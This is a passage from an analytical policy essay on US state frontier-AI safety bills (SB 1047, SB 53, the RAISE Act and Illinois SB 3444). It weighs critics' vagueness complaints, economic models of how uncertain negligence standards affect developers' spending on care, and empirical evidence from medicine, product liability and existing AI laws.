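| New York RAISE Act, original | Signed in 2025, since replaced | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Which harms developers must guard against |
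| New York RAISE Act, amended | In force from January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Which risks the act covers |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Back in the Senate's Assignments committee since May 2026 | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | Which harms developers can be shielded from liability for |
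| Anthropic's draft | Not enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | When a federal judge can halt a model |

In most of these bills, a high threshold helps companies because fewer dangers trigger a duty or a government power, but in SB 3444 it narrows their protection. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page describes a shield from liability for critical harms, which covers developers that did not cause the harms intentionally or recklessly and that published the required documents. A disaster that killed 99 people and did $900 million of damage would have been too small for the shield, so the developer could have been sued as usual.

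### What the numbers settle

The newer definitions in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act settle several of the disputes that SB 1047 would have left to a court. Twenty-two anthrax victims are too few to meet the threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage, because both laws exclude loss of equity value. Stolen money counts, because they cover loss of property as well as damage to it. The pathogen recipe is also an easier case, because information is exempt only if it is public "in a substantially similar form", and 30 scattered papers are not very similar to a finished recipe.

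In the other three cases the damage is below $1 billion, so SB 53 does not cover them unless more than 50 people die or suffer serious injuries. SB 53 excludes them because its threshold is higher, not because it is more precise. If an agent did $1.04 billion of damage across 40 companies, people could still dispute whether to add the break-ins together, but they would now be arguing about what "a single incident" means. SB 53 covers automated phishing more explicitly than SB 1047 did, because its list of crimes includes "theft by false pretense".

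An exhaustive list also has gaps. SB 53 leaves out the stadium bombing, and it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out itself, with no meaningful human oversight. SB 1047 covered a model that gave precise instructions for an attack on infrastructure, but if hackers followed such instructions and blacked out half of California, SB 53 would not cover the attack, even if the damage reached $20 billion.

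New York became less precise about causation when it adopted California's numbers. The original RAISE Act counted harm inflicted by another person against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. The amended act uses only the phrase "materially contribute", which is about as vague as SB 1047's "materially enabled".

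None of these bills sets a numerical threshold for likelihood. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to an epidemic that kills a million people, and another has an even chance of contributing to an accident that kills 40. The expected number of deaths is 100 for the first model and 20 for the second. Assuming no other serious injuries or large losses, SB 53 doesn't cover the second model, however likely the accident is. It covers the first only if a 1 in 10,000 chance is a "material" risk, and the act does not define "material". Aviation regulators, by contrast, expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to happen less than about once in a billion flying hours, a rate engineers can estimate from tests and the service records of parts. Frontier developers have no comparable records, so a legislature that set a probability for AI would require them to produce a number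 that nobody yet knows how to calculate.

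## What exactly did opponents say was too vague, and were they right?

Opponents of SB 1047 made at least five complaints under the heading of vagueness. They said that a developer could not know in advance how much care would be enough, which was the only complaint strictly about vagueness. They also said that the bill required developers to prove a negative, relied on tests that did not exist, made developers responsible for what other people did with their models, and would hurt open models and start-ups most. Many letters mixed these complaints together. The Legislature also kept amending the bill, so a complaint that was fair in April could be wrong by August.

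### Knowing what is enough

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which has investments in nearly 100 AI companies, made this complaint most fully. In a letter to Senator Wiener on 2 August, a16z (2024) objected that the bill defined "reasonable assurance" only by saying that it did not mean certainty. The firm argued that courts might define the term over time, but that until then the uncertainty would deter developers during the years that mattered most for AI.

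a16z had the definition right but overstated the lack of guidance. The text at the time made each developer write down which test results it considered sufficient, and the planned Frontier Model Division was to publish advice. But nobody would have officially approved a developer's choice. Wiener (2024), *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, presents this as a strength, pointing out that the bill did not require the licence or advance clearance that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended to Congress. With a licence, a developer would at least have known before release that it had done enough. a16z did not ask for one. It even objected to official guidelines for open models, partly because courts often use guidelines as a sign of what is reasonable, though this use is one of the main ways a vague duty becomes clearer.

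Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, organised a letter with more than 130 founders that also criticised the bill's "vague language", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). One of its examples was that the bill might cover Google's search algorithm. a16z complained that the definition of artificial intelligence contained undefined words such as "outputs" and "environments". Both firms overlooked that, however broad the definition, the bill covered a newly trained model only if it passed thresholds for both computing power and cost. Wiener's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (1 July 2024) made this point and invited both firms to suggest clearer wording. He said neither had yet sent him a detailed proposal.

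Two narrower complaints were better founded:

- In April CalChamber, the California Chamber of Commerce, noted that developers had to report a model's "unsafe behavior" without being told what "unsafe" meant. The final text dropped the word and covered only incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm.
- NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition that included the tech trade group, objected that the cost threshold used the "average market prices of cloud compute", when large customers negotiate their own prices. That was true, but it mattered only to a developer close to $100 million, and the final text let the developer make a reasonable assessment of the cost itself.

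The August amendments switched to reasonable care, a standard that Brookings notes has hundreds of years of precedent, but critics still wanted to know who would apply it. "Who evaluates this? A government board?" asked Dane Grace, a manager at the cybersecurity company Brinqa, in SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics*. The Board of Frontier Models would have overseen guidance and thresholds, but an outside auditor would have judged a company's compliance first, then perhaps the Attorney General, and finally a court. A developer might have waited years for a binding answer. This complaint still applied after the amendments, though in a milder form than a16z's version.

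### Guarantees and jail

Many opponents said developers would have to prove that their models could never do harm. On 11 March, Chamber of Progress (2024), a tech industry association, wrote that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", and that a positive safety determination, the finding that exempted a model from most of the bill, looked "effectively impossible". In May the AI Alliance, a group launched by IBM and Meta, argued the point more carefully in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. It reasoned that fine-tuning a model (training it further) "could introduce almost anything", and that the bill counted whatever abilities outside experts could bring out that way, so few if any models would qualify for the exemption.

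That was roughly right about the most capable models, but a developer with suitable safeguards could train and release a model without the exemption. Chamber of Progress left this out when it predicted that the provision alone would bring development "to a halt". The R Street Institute, the International Center for Law & Economics and other policy groups also left it out of a joint letter. They wrote that the exemption "would require developers to guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models, but a company that did not claim the exemption would not have had to guarantee anything.

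The Legislature abolished the exemption in June, but the complaint continued. On 9 August CalChamber still said the bill required a "positive safety determination" before training, although the Legislature had dropped that term in April. Researchers at Caltech said the confidence the bill supposedly demanded was "virtually impossible" to reach. Brookings, which quotes their letter, thinks this misreading of "reasonable assurance" probably helped get the phrase removed from the bill.

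CalChamber's coalition repeated the charge even after the Legislature had adopted reasonable care. Its floor alert, *Vote "No" on SB 1047*, compared developers to engine makers who had to "guarantee" that nobody would ever build a dangerous car around their engine, and who were "automatically liable" if somebody did. The final text required no such guarantee, and it made developers liable for a harm only if they had broken one of the bill's requirements. The critics had a point about the June text, which counted inconclusive test results against the developer, but the August amendments had largely addressed it.

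Y Combinator went further and claimed that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", because they had to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener rightly called this "categorically false", since perjury requires a deliberate lie. a16z's *SB 1047 What You Need to Know With Anjney Midha* made the more careful claim that a developer could go to jail for misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency. That is accurate if the misrepresentation was deliberate.

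By August a16z accepted that Wiener was "generally correct" about perjury, but it now objected that company officers would have to swear to imprecise things, such as the magnitude of a possible catastrophe. It argued that their lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates less informative. The firm cited research on financial reporting which found that, beyond a certain point, more disclosure was associated with worse decisions by analysts. This was a sensible objection to putting forecasts under oath, and the Legislature addressed it two weeks later by removing the perjury penalty.

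### Tests that did not exist

In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, Representative Zoe Lofgren of San Jose, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy" (Lofgren, 2024). She said that the bill made firms follow voluntary guidance from industry and from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, although this guidance "does not yet exist". She said there were also no standardised evaluations that would let a developer say with confidence whether a system could cause a critical harm. a16z had similarly objected that auditors would have no agreed benchmarks to audit against.

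Wiener replied four days later that NIST had published detailed draft guidance in July, and that the largest developers had already promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would test for these dangers. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they waited for standards to become completely clear. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, a youth group that co-sponsored the bill, answered a later letter from House Democrats by pointing out in *Setting the Record Straight* that the bill did not make NIST's guidance compulsory in any case.

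Lofgren's claim about guidance was mostly wrong, since a draft existed and the final text required developers only to consider such guidance. Her objection about evaluations was stronger. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies backed the bill in September, and according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), they thought it "feasible and appropriate" to test whether the most powerful models could cause severe harms. They were in a good position to know, but running a test is easier than agreeing on what result is acceptable. Companies chose their own pass marks under their voluntary promises, whereas SB 1047 could have let a court decide that a company's pass mark was too low, with no accepted standard to consult.

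The August amendments eased this problem by letting developers settle their tests later, but could not solve it. On 19 August the House Science Committee Democrats welcomed the changes but still called AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and said researchers disagreed even about definitions.

The complaint held up as a description of the science, but it is an awkward argument against a general duty in particular, because a legislature can hardly write a precise list of required tests if nobody knows which tests to require. Lofgren avoided this problem by asking the Legislature to set the bill aside for further study. Anyone who wants a clearer law now but thinks the tests do not exist has to explain what that law would contain.

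### Answering for strangers

Another complaint was that developers would be held liable for other people's crimes. In April CalChamber argued that the user who intended the harm should be liable, and in August its coalition added an example in which somebody fine-tunes a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. Lofgren also warned against holding a developer liable for misuse "downstream".

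Wiener's first answer was that developers could already be sued under ordinary negligence law if their models contributed to harm. *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* made the same point. a16z replied that this liability is limited in practice, because contracts cover most uses of software and often rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. Those limits matter to a business whose accounting software fails, but much less to people who catch a disease, since they have signed no contract with the developer and their loss is not purely financial. But a16z was right that SB 1047 added new remedies, including court orders to shut down or delete a model.

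Wiener also overstated his case. He wrote in a letter on 1 July that the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer skipped its safety work and a catastrophe then occurred. But the June text let the state seek civil penalties before anyone was hurt, so critics had some reason to distrust his reassurances.

Brookings notes that under the 16 May version, somebody could alter another company's model indefinitely without taking over responsibility for it. The Legislature later set a limit, and in the final text responsibility passed to anyone whose fine-tuning met the bill's thresholds. The person in the coalition's example could probably have stayed far below them, so the original developer would still have had to consider such misuse. But the developer could have argued that it took reasonable care and that the remaining risk was not unreasonable, so the coalition was wrong to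 claim that it would be liable "regardless of the acts of intervening third parties".

The remaining disagreement is about who should be responsible for misuse, which is a separate question from whether the bill was vague. The bill was fairly clear that developers had to take precautions against foreseeable misuse, and nothing in it excused the criminal.

### Open models and start-ups

An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The AI Alliance objected in May that the bill required developers of large models to be able to shut them down, which is impossible once strangers have copies. Wiener said that the requirement had never covered models outside a developer's control and that amendments in June had made this "crystal clear". But a16z noticed that the amended text limited the shutdown duty to models "controlled by a developer" only when it mentioned derivatives,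 not covered models themselves. Brookings agrees that the wording could have caused confusion. The critics were right that the amended wording was unclear, and the final text added the missing words.

They also raised a more serious problem for open models that no drafting could fix. According to Brookings, a committed person can strip the safeguards from a leading open model in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. If a model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon, its developer would struggle to show that releasing the weights was careful, because it could not rely on the safeguards or recall the copies. The International Center for Law & Economics and its co-signatories predicted a gradual "phasing out" of open models near the frontier. That was plausible for dangerous models but exaggerated for others, because a developer could have released an open model after testing it and finding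 no serious danger. Brookings adds that ordinary negligence law may already discourage the same releases.

The claims about start-ups were weaker. a16z wrote that even young companies routinely spend over $100 million on training, but its evidence was that many of them had raised more than that. A company that raises $150 million could divide it between salaries, experiments and three models without spending $100 million on any one model.

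The firm also argued that falling computing costs would soon bring many start-ups under the bill. For models trained from scratch, falling costs would have the opposite effect. A model had to pass both thresholds, and as prices fell, a given amount of computing would be less likely to cost $100 million. The International Center for Law & Economics and its co-signatories complained of this effect, saying that a competitor could train a similar model six months later for less and escape regulation. But a16z had a point about fine-tuning. The version of the bill it was reading set a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations and no minimum cost. At $100 million for 10^26 operations, that much fine-tuning would cost about $30 million, but the figure would fall every year. The $10 million minimum, added in August, kept cheaper fine-tuning from being covered as prices fell.

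Start-ups were more exposed to larger companies' decisions. Lofgren pointed out that small firms use advanced models because big companies have released them, and that big companies might stop doing so. The AI Alliance still had that concern when it urged Newsom to veto the final bill. The concern about the bill's effects was reasonable, but clearer wording would not necessarily have resolved it, since a precise ban on releasing the weights of certain models would have hurt the same start-ups.

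OpenAI did not make any of these complaints about the wording. In its letter to Wiener on 21 August, OpenAI (2024), it asked for federal rules that would bring "clarity and certainty", but it identified no unclear provision. It mainly objected that weapons risks and national security belonged to the federal government. Wiener responded that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That is true of the wording but slightly unfair overall, since OpenAI did object to state agencies enforcing safety protocols for weapons risks.

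### Can release ever be reasonable?

CalChamber's coalition raised the best question in any of the letters when it wrote about the final wording in late August. It asked whether it is "ever reasonable to move forward" with a model if the developer cannot "totally eliminate" the possibility that somebody will later use it to cause a critical harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. No developer of a capable model can eliminate that possibility, so if the answer were no, the duty of reasonable care would amount to a ban.

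Developers could comply with the bill without eliminating all risk, because its standard was "unreasonable risk," a phrase the coalition left out. They had to take reasonable care to avoid producing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, and the separate ban on release also applied only if there was an unreasonable risk. If every risk above zero were unreasonable, the word "unreasonable" would add nothing, and courts try to avoid readings that make words in a statute redundant. The bill's history also supports this reading, since the Legislature had abandoned the February test, which came much closer to requiring developers to rule danger out.

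People already live with this kind of risk. Farmers use ammonium nitrate as fertiliser, and bombers have used it to kill people. A company that sells it cannot be sure that no customer will ever make a bomb, but few would call it unreasonable to sell a few sacks to a farmer the company has known for years. Selling several tonnes for cash to a stranger who has no farm would be unreasonable. Misuse is possible in both cases, but the sales differ in how likely it is and how easily the seller could have prevented it.

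The same reasoning gives fairly clear answers for some models. If testers find that a model gives a would-be attacker little more help than a textbook, its developer could release it, even though somebody might one day misuse it. If the model would let a biology student produce a dangerous virus, publishing the weights with safeguards that anyone can strip out for a few dollars would almost certainly be unreasonable. The developer would have a much better case if it kept that model on its own servers, blocked the dangerous questions, paid outsiders to attack the filter and banned suspicious users, although some risk would remain.

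The difficulty lies between these cases, and the size of the possible harm makes it worse. The bill did not say how much risk was too much. A court might or might not accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of contributing to a deadly epidemic for the sake of a model that speeds up medical research, and the developer could not reliably measure either the risk or the benefit. If the epidemic happened, jurors might find it hard to believe that the risk had ever looked small.

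The coalition was wrong to suggest that no release could be reasonable, but right that a developer whose precautions were borderline could not be sure they would count as reasonable. Only a company that wanted to be certain of never losing in court would have had to stay out of the business. Most makers of dangerous products don't have that certainty either, though they usually have better records of how often things go wrong.

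### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) objected mainly to what the bill covered, not to vague wording. He argued that because it regulated models by their cost and computing power, it could miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and give the public a "false sense of security". He also objected that it applied "stringent standards" to a large model's most basic functions, regardless of whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He did not mention reasonable care or unreasonable risk, or complain that developers could not tell what to do.

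Of the five complaints, he came closest to Lofgren's when he demanded regulation based on "empirical evidence and science". He also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology, which, if anything, favors broad standards because they need less rewriting than detailed ones. The only thing he said "must be clear" was the consequences for bad actors.

Newsom's veto message did not include the vagueness complaint, though opponents had pressed it on him directly and it may still have influenced him. He could easily have adopted it, as New York's governor did with her own state's bill the following year. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. TheZvi, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, found this hard to reconcile with the veto, since the bill mainly required developers to write, publish and follow safety protocols. In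 his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Senator Scott Wiener complained that the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, and called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no empirical basis.

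## Does an uncertain standard make developers too careful or not careful enough?

An uncertain standard can lead a company to spend more on safety than the danger justifies, or too little, depending on how unpredictable the courts are and how much the company has to lose. The critics who warned that SB 1047 would chill development assumed that an unclear duty would make companies more careful, but economists have argued since the 1980s that it might make them less careful.

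### Choosing care before knowing the standard

Craswell and Calfee (1984), in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards*, and then Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, asked how a profit-seeking company behaves when it has to choose its precautions before it knows what a court will require. A journal version of the second paper followed in 1986. The company chooses the amount to spend on care, x, that makes this sum as small as possible:

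x + p(x) × D × L(x)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident when the company spends x on care, D is the damage the accident would do, and L(x) is the chance that a court would then hold the company liable. Both chances fall as the company spends more. (Calfee and Craswell's algebra measures carelessness instead of care, but the reasoning is the same.) The cost to society is x + p(x) × D, without L, because an accident does the same damage whether or not a court makes the company pay for it. Economists usually define reasonable care as the level that minimizes this cost.

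Suppose a developer's model might contribute to an accident that causes $1,000 million in damage, and the developer can spend one of four amounts on care. The table gives the cost of each choice and, where liability is uncertain, its probability in brackets.

| Spending on care | Chance of an accident | Cost to society | Developer's cost, clear $30m standard | Developer's cost, mild uncertainty | Developer's cost, great uncertainty |
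|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | 10% | $110m | $110m | $110m (100%) | $35m (25%) |
| $30m | 5% | $80m | $30m | $70m (80%) | $40m (20%) |
| $60m | 3% | $90m | $60m | $61.5m (5%) | $64.5m (15%) |
| $100m | 2.5% | $125m | $100m | $100m (0%) | $102.5m (10%) |

Society does best when the developer spends $30 million, because spending another $30 million would prevent only $20 million of expected harm. If the law clearly requires $30 million of care, the developer spends exactly that. It would be liable for any accident if it spent less, and it would gain nothing by spending more because it would already owe nothing for an accident.

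Under mild uncertainty, the developer expects that a court would find it careless if it spent $10 million, would probably do so if it spent $30 million, and would hardly ever do so if it spent $60 million. Spending $30 million now costs it $70 million on average, because it has an 80 per cent chance of paying for the $50 million of expected harm that remains. Spending $60 million costs it $61.5 million on average, so it spends twice as much as it should.

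When the standard is very uncertain, the developer has little idea what a court would do. It has a 75 per cent chance of escaping liability if it spends only $10 million, and a 90 per cent chance if it spends $100 million. The cheapest choice is now to spend $10 million, although that carries the highest chance of an accident.

### Why the direction flips

Extra care makes an accident less likely and, if one happens, makes the developer more likely to win in court. Society gains from fewer accidents but not from the developer's better chances in court.

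Under mild uncertainty, raising spending from $30 million to $60 million cuts the developer's expected liability by $38.5 million. Only $16 million of that comes from making the accident less likely, which would not justify spending the extra $30 million. The other $22.5 million comes from the chance of liability falling from 80 to 5 per cent. Under great uncertainty, the chance of liability hardly changes with spending, so this gain almost disappears. Raising spending from $10 million to $30 million would spare potential victims $50 million of expected harm. But the developer would rarely have to pay for that harm, so its expected liability falls by just $15 million, less than the extra $20 million it would spend.

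Calfee and Craswell's general condition, rewritten in terms of care, is that a company already spending the socially best amount gains by spending a little more if

−L′(x) ÷ (1 − L(x)) > −p′(x) ÷ p(x)

where L′ and p′ are the rates at which the two chances change as spending rises. The left side is the percentage rate at which extra care improves the company's chance of escaping liability, and the right side is the percentage rate at which it reduces the chance of an accident. If most courts would draw the line in about the same place, a little extra care near that line helps the company a great deal. If their views are widely scattered, it helps very little.

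Calfee and Craswell add that too little care is most likely when the best precautions would reduce the risk almost to zero. Some AI dangers may be like that. If a developer could make a model nearly useless to bioterrorists by leaving some virology papers out of its training data, little expected harm would remain after that step, and the developer would have less reason to go beyond it. Too much care is more likely when the danger stays large whatever the developer does.

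The example's 80 per cent chance of liability at $30 million assumes that the developer expects most courts to demand more than the socially best amount. If that chance were 50 per cent, and the other figures for mild uncertainty stayed the same, spending $30 million would have an expected cost of $55 million, the lowest of the four choices. But companies can usually choose amounts in between. If spending $40 million left a 4.2 per cent chance of an accident and a 20 per cent chance of liability, the expected cost would be $48.4 million, so the developer would still overspend a little. Calfee and Craswell show that a company may take too much care even if courts are equally likely to be too strict and too lenient.

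At the other extreme, if the chance of liability stayed at 40 per cent whatever the developer did, spending $10 million and spending $30 million would have the same expected total cost, and below 40 per cent the careless choice of $10 million would be cheaper. The chance could be that low even under a clearly worded standard, because victims of an epidemic might never find out that the attacker used a model, or which one.

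### Paying for the whole accident or only part of it

Calfee and Craswell found that the pull towards too much care disappears if a careless company has to pay only for the additional harm its carelessness caused. *Legal Error* (Schwartz 1998), a review of this literature, sets out an argument by the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady that negligence law already works this way. In Kahan's example, a court decides that a cricket ground with a ten-foot fence should have had an eleven-foot one. If a ball flies over at twenty feet and hits somebody, the lower fence did not cause the injury, so the ground should not have to pay. California's standard jury instruction on causation has an optional sentence to the same effect.

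In the mild case in the table, this rule cuts the expected liability of a developer that spends $30 million from $40 million to $16.25 million. If a court decides that the developer should have spent $60 million, the developer pays only for the two percentage points of risk that the extra spending would have removed. Its total expected cost is $46.25 million if it spends $30 million and $60.25 million if it spends $60 million, so it goes back to spending the right amount.

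Courts may find the rule hard to apply to AI. A judge can see how high a ball flew, but would find it much harder to decide whether a terrorist who got past a developer's filter would also have got past a better one. Schwartz suggests that when this question is too difficult, courts often ignore it and make the careless party pay for all the harm, which restores the incentive to take too much care. But a victim normally has to prove causation, and a court that insisted on proof might not hold the developer liable at all. That would lower the chance of liability for careful and careless developers alike, and push them towards too little care.

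Schwartz also describes models in which a company can only comply or not comply. In these models, mistakes by courts always reduce compliance, because a company may lose despite complying or win without complying. These models fit a decision such as whether to run a safety trial better than a decision about how large the trial should be.

### Companies that could not pay

So far in the example, the developer has been able to pay the full $1,000 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed companies that could not pay for all the harm they caused. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses only $30,000, and so takes the same care as if the harm were $30,000. Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, because under negligence a company that takes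 the required care owes nothing. In the example, a developer facing a clear negligence standard would spend the required $30 million if it had more than $200 million to lose, whereas under strict liability it would need to have more than $400 million to lose.

An uncertain standard removes part of that advantage. Under a clear standard, a start-up with $300 million to lose would spend $30 million on care, because spending only $10 million would cost it $40 million on average. Under the mild uncertainty that makes a rich developer spend $60 million, spending $30 million would cost the start-up $42 million on average and spending $10 million would still cost it $40 million, so it would spend $10 million. The same vague duty can therefore make the largest companies too careful and the smallest not careful enough.

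No company could pay for an epidemic that killed millions of people, so in a catastrophe that bad, every developer is in the start-up's position. SB 1047 would also have limited what a developer could lose by capping civil penalties, although the state could have sued for damages as well.

Insurance can help, but companies with few assets have little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium for full cover would pay for losses that the person would never have had to bear. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory insurance tends to improve care if insurers can observe how much care is taken, and weakens the incentive to take care if they cannot. An insurer could check whether a developer keeps its model's weights on secure servers, but would find it harder to judge whether its testers had looked hard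 enough for dangerous abilities.

According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect quick payment, but the cap doesn't limit the harm an accident could do. It also leaves operators little financial reason to prevent the worst accidents, so detailed safety regulation has to provide the incentive.

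Limited assets can also change the kind of care that companies take. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution*, an article in the *International Review of Law and Economics*, shows that such companies may put too much into preventing accidents and too little into limiting the damage, since victims bear part of the harm anyway. A developer with limited assets might pay for filters that stop most attackers but neglect ways to detect and contain the attacks that get through.

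### Reputation and the choice not to release

A company that causes a disaster may lose customers and investors whatever a court decides. If an accident would cost the developer in the example more than $100 million in lost business, it would return to spending $30 million on care instead of $10 million, even under great uncertainty. The prospect of lost business has this effect only if the public can trace the accident to the developer's model.

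The developer can also decide not to release the model. Under a clear negligence standard it may release too readily, because a careful developer pays for its precautions but not for the harm that remains. In the example, it would release any model that earned more than $30 million, although the cost to society is $80 million. Mild uncertainty raises the developer's cost to $61.5 million. Suppose a model would earn the developer $55 million and be worth another $100 million to its users, so that its benefits far exceed its cost to society. The developer would release it under a clear standard but not under mild uncertainty, and this is the loss critics mean when they speak of a chill.

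Companies have good reason to dislike uncertainty even if it does not make them more careful. Baker and Raskolnikov point out in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that uncertainty may make a company slightly more or less careful but clearly reduces its profits. They use this to explain why large companies lobby for clear rules and will accept less favourable ones to get them. In the example, the developer's cost rises from $30 million to $61.5 million under mild uncertainty, and to $35 million under great uncertainty, when it takes less care than before. Industry complaints about a vague law are therefore good evidence that it raises companies' costs, but not that it makes them too careful.

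### Doctors, manufacturers and app developers

SB 1047 never took effect, so nobody can measure how developers responded to it. Schwartz wrote in 1998 that the theory was much less useful in practice because evidence was lacking about courts' errors and how people respond to them. Researchers have since learned more, mostly in other fields.

In the most direct test, a laboratory experiment, researchers made a legal threshold more or less predictable and observed what participants chose. As the theory predicts, participants were too cautious when the threshold was slightly unpredictable and not cautious enough when it was very unpredictable. But even slight unpredictability made individuals behave erratically. Participants risked small sums and had no lawyers, so the result supports the theory but doesn't show whether a frontier developer would be too careful or not careful enough.

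Medicine has the best field evidence, because doctors owe a duty of reasonable care and American states have changed their malpractice laws at different times. Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, compared elderly patients treated for serious heart disease in states that had and had not limited malpractice liability. Reforms that directly reduced the liability pressure on doctors cut hospital spending by 5 to 9 per cent, with no substantial effect on deaths or complications. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied active-duty soldiers, who could not sue over care in military hospitals. They found suggestive evidence that this immunity reduced inpatient spending by about 5 per cent, again without measurable harm to patients.

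These studies suggest that liability does make some professionals too careful, but the effect is modest. They also measure the threat of being sued, not the vagueness of the standard, and doctors can charge for extra tests, while a developer pays for its own. *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior* (Frakes, 2013) is more relevant because it examines a change in the standard itself. When states began judging doctors by national practice instead of local custom, the gap between state and national rates of various treatments shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. Doctors evidently respond to what a standard requires, even when it is only a general duty. But they had an established national practice to copy, which frontier developers lack.

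Evidence on manufacturers bears more directly on the claim about innovation. Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that low and moderate liability costs were associated with more product research, and very high costs with less. At the sample average, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15 per cent, perhaps because companies were designing safer products.

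*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) found that liability risk clearly reduced innovation in a more specific case. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued the large chemical companies that had supplied the material. Patenting of implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices, although the suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not change significantly. The suppliers made little money from implants, so leaving that market cost them less than the risk of lawsuits. A company that gives away an AI model's weights is in a similar position, which makes this the best evidence for the worry that start-ups would lose access to open models. But the study concerns the size of the liability risk, and a clear rule that exposed suppliers to the same lawsuits might have had the same effect.

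The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, requires "appropriate" security measures, a standard much like reasonable care. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. After the law took effect, about a third of available apps disappeared and the rate of new apps fell by half. That is a large deterrent effect, but the GDPR also contains many detailed requirements, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of the vague duties. Most apps also come from small developers, who can less easily afford compliance than a company that spends $100 million on training a model.

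### State AI laws

Evidence about AI laws is thinner, and some of it points towards too little compliance. New York City's Local Law 144 has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), only nineteen audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found audit reports from 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools, so the investigators could not tell how many were breaking the law. The city's fines are at most $1,500 per violation, so the law is a poor guide to how companies would respond to a duty with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

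California's AB 2013, which requires generative AI developers to disclose information about their training data, may have a similar problem. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that a developer may rationally ignore the law, since penalties are at most $2,500 per violation and disclosure could expose the developer to much larger copyright or privacy claims. This prediction is based on incentives, not on evidence of what developers have done.

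People who expect a chilling effect also rely mostly on evidence from other industries. Levine (2025), in *Opportunity Costs of State and Local AI Regulation*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, applies existing research on regulation and innovation to state AI bills. *To Build or Not to Build* (2026) lists regulation among the reasons organisations abandon AI systems, and describes "regulatory flight", in which they avoid places with stricter laws. Companies may do this because a law is strict, even if it is clearly written.

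The argument for the opposite view is no stronger. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a financial programme whose participants raised 15 per cent more funding and were 50 per cent more likely to raise capital. The figures match research on Britain's regulatory sandbox, which lets selected companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. If anything, they suggest that investors value official reassurance, which a general duty of care does not provide.

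Colorado's AI Act of 2024 has the wording closest to SB 1047's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that it requires developers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination. But the legislature postponed the act's start from February to June 2026, so companies had no enforceable duty to respond to before then.

California's SB 53 will not provide a clear test either. It allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published safety framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) considers it legally unclear what counts as a violation. Even the maximum fine would hardly affect a choice between spending $30 million and $60 million on care, however uncertain the developer was about the law. Researchers would also struggle to find a comparison group, because there are only a handful of frontier developers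 and they release the same models everywhere, whereas studies of doctors can compare thousands of them in different states.

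## Could a court strike down such a duty as unconstitutionally vague?

A court could strike down a duty of reasonable care for frontier developers, but probably would not if the penalties were civil and the duty concerned safety precautions rather than speech. A law can be constitutional even if it is expensive for companies to interpret. SB 1047 never took effect, so no court considered it. The closest test was a lawsuit against Colorado's duty of reasonable care on AI discrimination, and Colorado repealed that duty before any judge ruled on it.

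### Fair notice and arbitrary enforcement

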